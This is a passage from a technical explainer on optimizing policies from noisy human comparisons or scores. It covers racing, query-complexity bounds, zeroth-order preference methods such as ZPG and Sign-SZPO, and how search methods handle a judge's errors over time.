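Races clearly helped with the ordinary mountain car, where they were compared with several fixed numbers of runs, including poor choices. For the car with noisy sensors, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested only the best fixed number, and it was just as reliable as the races. A race with a lower confidence level learned faster on that car, since an early mistake does little harm and later generations can correct it. Races did worse on the swimmers, which Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tentatively attribute to setting the limit too high for the longer swimmer.

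In a standard race, each undecided variant runs once between checks. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, argue for increasing the number of runs between checks as the race goes on. This reduces the number of checks and therefore of confidence intervals, so each interval can be narrower for the same overall risk of error.

A race can use comparisons instead of scores. For each pair of variants, it estimates how often a run of one beats a run of the other, and it stops once the intervals around these estimates are narrow enough to identify which variants beat the most rivals. Counting wins also gives an order when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. But if every run of one variant is compared with every run of another, 10 variants with 50 runs each require 112,500 comparisons per generation, which only a program could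 realistically make.

A policy can also win more often than another despite having a lower average return. In the earlier example, the short cut to the dock earned slightly more on average than the long way, but its door was usually shut, so the long way wins 70% of single-run comparisons even if the judge never errs. More runs would only make the race more likely to choose the long way.

### How fast can a search improve?

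Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved limits that apply to any search using only noisy scores or comparisons. The proofs assume a single smooth peak that curves downwards in every direction at least as sharply as some parabola. The table shows the expected shortfall from the peak after T scores or comparisons in a search over n parameters, leaving out constants and logarithms.

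| Feedback | No method can beat | Their method achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, with an error rate held below ½ however close the pair | e^(−T/n) | e^(−√(T/n)) |
| Comparisons, with errors approaching ½ in proportion as the gap closes | √(n/T) | √(n³/T) |
| Scores with random noise of constant size | √(n/T) | √(n³/T) |

The uniform-flip judge, in the first row, allows by far the fastest search. *Statistical Learning and Optimization Based on Comparative Judgments* (Nowak, 2013) describes a method that changes one parameter at a time and uses comparisons to halve the interval containing the best value. At each halving, the method repeats the comparison and takes a majority vote to guard against wrong answers. If the judge errs 20% of the time even on near ties, a handful of repeats settles any pair, so the halving can continue indefinitely.

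The second row includes a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model. Close to the peak, her answers become nearly random, and reducing the shortfall to a quarter takes 16 times as many questions. This matches the docking example, where halving the distance from the peak reduced the shortfall to a quarter. As before, each mistake on a near tie does little harm, but these mistakes greatly increase the number of questions needed for the last improvements.

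Scores and comparisons have the same rate in T, even though scores seem to carry more information. This is partly because a search can turn two noisy scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, and bell-shaped noise then produces exactly the kind of errors in the second row. Scores might still need fewer questions. The stricter limit Nowak cites for scores, √(n²/T), allows an advantage of up to a factor of n, or 100 for a policy with 100 parameters. A search that could observe noisy gradients would do much better than one using scores or comparisons, with a shortfall proportional to 1/T.

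Neural-network policies rarely have a single peak. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, analyse a search that makes one random variant, compares it with the current policy, and moves there if the variant wins. If every answer is right with probability at least ½ + p, bringing the average slope of the landscape down to q takes a number of comparisons proportional to

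k / (p²q²)

Here k is the number of directions in parameter space that affect the result, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. For one language model with 355 million parameters, k was about 207 on a simple fine-tuning task. Since p is half of 1 − 2ε, raising the flip rate ε from 10% to 40% multiplies the number of evaluations needed by 16. A slope near zero means only that small changes no longer help, so the search may have stopped at a mediocre policy.

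When errors cluster on near ties, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to k²/q⁴, so halving the slope multiplies it by 16 instead of four. That result also requires a judge who reports her confidence and is seldom confident about near ties. This may be hard for people, since in the robot-arm study their confidence was a poor guide to their consistency.

Both results assume a smooth landscape, but a robot's return can change sharply when a slight difference in steering makes it hit the door frame. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) gives what it describes as the first guarantees for landscapes with sharp corners, but they don't cover sudden jumps.

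### A person as the scoring function

An optician who asks "better or worse?" after each lens change is running this kind of search, with the patient as judge. Jamieson and colleagues also mention fitting hearing aids, and *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) cites work on walking patterns for exoskeletons and on spinal cord stimulation. These problems suit the method because they have few parameters and only the patient can feel the result.

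Nowak cites psychological research showing that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they give ratings. If they do give ratings, CMA-ES tolerates the common problem of a rater becoming stricter over time. This does no harm as long as the rater is consistent within each batch, because CMA-ES never compares scores from different batches. An elitist strategy would keep comparing the new, stricter ratings with a generous earlier one.

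The number of judgements is the main obstacle. Sorting 10 variants by comparing two at a time takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and sorting 21 takes at least 66. At 12 seconds per comparison, the time people needed to compare robot-arm videos, sorting 21 variants would take about 13 minutes, and 100 generations would take 22 hours. That leaves no time to repeat comparisons, so a tired owner's mistakes would affect the search uncorrected. Even with the error-free expert in the 2011 maze, the evolution strategy required the expert to view more than three times as many policies as the preference-based learner did.

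### Updating the policy straight from comparisons

Some recent methods estimate which way to move the policy from human comparisons, without fitting a reward model. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, call theirs ZPG. For the docking robot, it would nudge all the policy's parameters a distance μ in a random direction v and record pairs of runs, one from the old policy and one from the new. A panel of people judges each pair. If 73% of them prefer the new run, the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 implies a gap of 1 point. ZPG averages these gaps over all the pairs and changes the parameters in proportion to

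(n / μ) · (average gap) · v

If the average gap is negative, the policy moves in the direction opposite to the nudge, so a bad nudge is as informative as a good one. A smaller nudge size μ gives a more accurate estimate of the local slope, but it also makes the runs more alike, and dividing by μ magnifies any error in the panel's answers.

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a grid of 25 squares where 40% of moves went in the opposite direction. It reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a learner with a reward model and 1.71 for a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains. Each update used 1,000 pairs of runs and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million judgements. A panel of 1,000 judges measures a 73% preference to within about 1.4 percentage points, so the learner faced hardly any ranking noise.

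With 100 judges per pair and a different model of their errors, ZPG still reached 2.02, compared with 1.63 for the learner with a reward model, though its performance fluctuated more during training. These tests show that the method can work when feedback is plentiful, but not how well it would work with one fallible owner. The theoretical bound on the number of judgements also grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters raises it about 256-fold. The number needed in practice may grow much more slowly.

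ZPG requires an accurate description of how the judges' errors depend on the gap. If some answers are flipped and the description leaves this out, ZPG will underestimate the gaps, as a reward model would. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes this requirement by using only the majority's verdict on whether the nudge helped. Uniform flips then make the verdict less certain but don't change which answer is more likely.

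A majority verdict would again reject the short cut, which loses most single-run comparisons despite its higher average. Sign-SZPO therefore allows the judge to compare batches of runs by average quality. With ten runs in each batch, a judge who never erred would prefer the short cut 62% of the time, up from 30% with single runs. The gap below which the verdict may be wrong shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes batches four times as large. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average many runs accurately.

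The search by El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues also uses no reward model. It was competitive with ZPG, DPO and a learner with a reward model on six simulated movement tasks, when all had the same number of queries and the simulated judges made several of the errors in the B-Pref benchmark. The judges' confidence came from a formula based on the true rewards, which real judges couldn't match.

In other extensions, judges give more feedback or see less of the system. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people mark which run is better and whether each run is harmless. In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), each agent in a network has a judge who sees only that agent and its neighbours.

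### Fading or outvoted

An evolution strategy mostly discards its old scores. If the centre of its cloud of candidates moves a fifth of the way towards each new estimate of the peak, an error in one estimate loses 20% of its remaining influence every generation and has 11% left after ten. CMA-ES retains somewhat more information because past winners also shape the cloud. With default settings, its record of recent directions goes back about 3 or 4 generations when there are 10 parameters and about 100 generations when there are 397.

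But each generation also brings new mistakes. If the number of runs, batch size and learning rate stay fixed, the search eventually moves around the peak, and further generations don't bring it closer.

A preference-based learner usually keeps every answer. Akrour and colleagues, for example, stored the rankings in an archive. A wrong answer stays there permanently, but correct answers about similar runs can outweigh it, and random errors cancel out better as the archive grows.

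Neither approach corrects an error the owner makes every time, such as overlooking scrapes. If she starts to notice them, an evolution strategy uses her new standard in the next generation, but preference-based policy learning still uses her old answers too. Suppose she has judged 100 pairs in which the faster run scrapes the wall, and got 80 of them wrong. She then has to judge 61 more such pairs correctly before her right answers outnumber her wrong ones.

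Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, prove guarantees for a learner whose goal may change after every comparison, provided each goal has a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The learner's average excess loss over the best single choice in hindsight shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of comparisons, so halving it can take 16 times as many comparisons. For smooth, strongly curved losses, it takes about four times as many.

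ZPG discards old information even faster than CMA-ES, since each update uses only new judgements. Zhang and Ying suggest adding momentum, which would reuse earlier judgements by carrying part of each update into the next. Random errors from several updates could then cancel out, but the policy would take longer to respond when the owner changed her mind.
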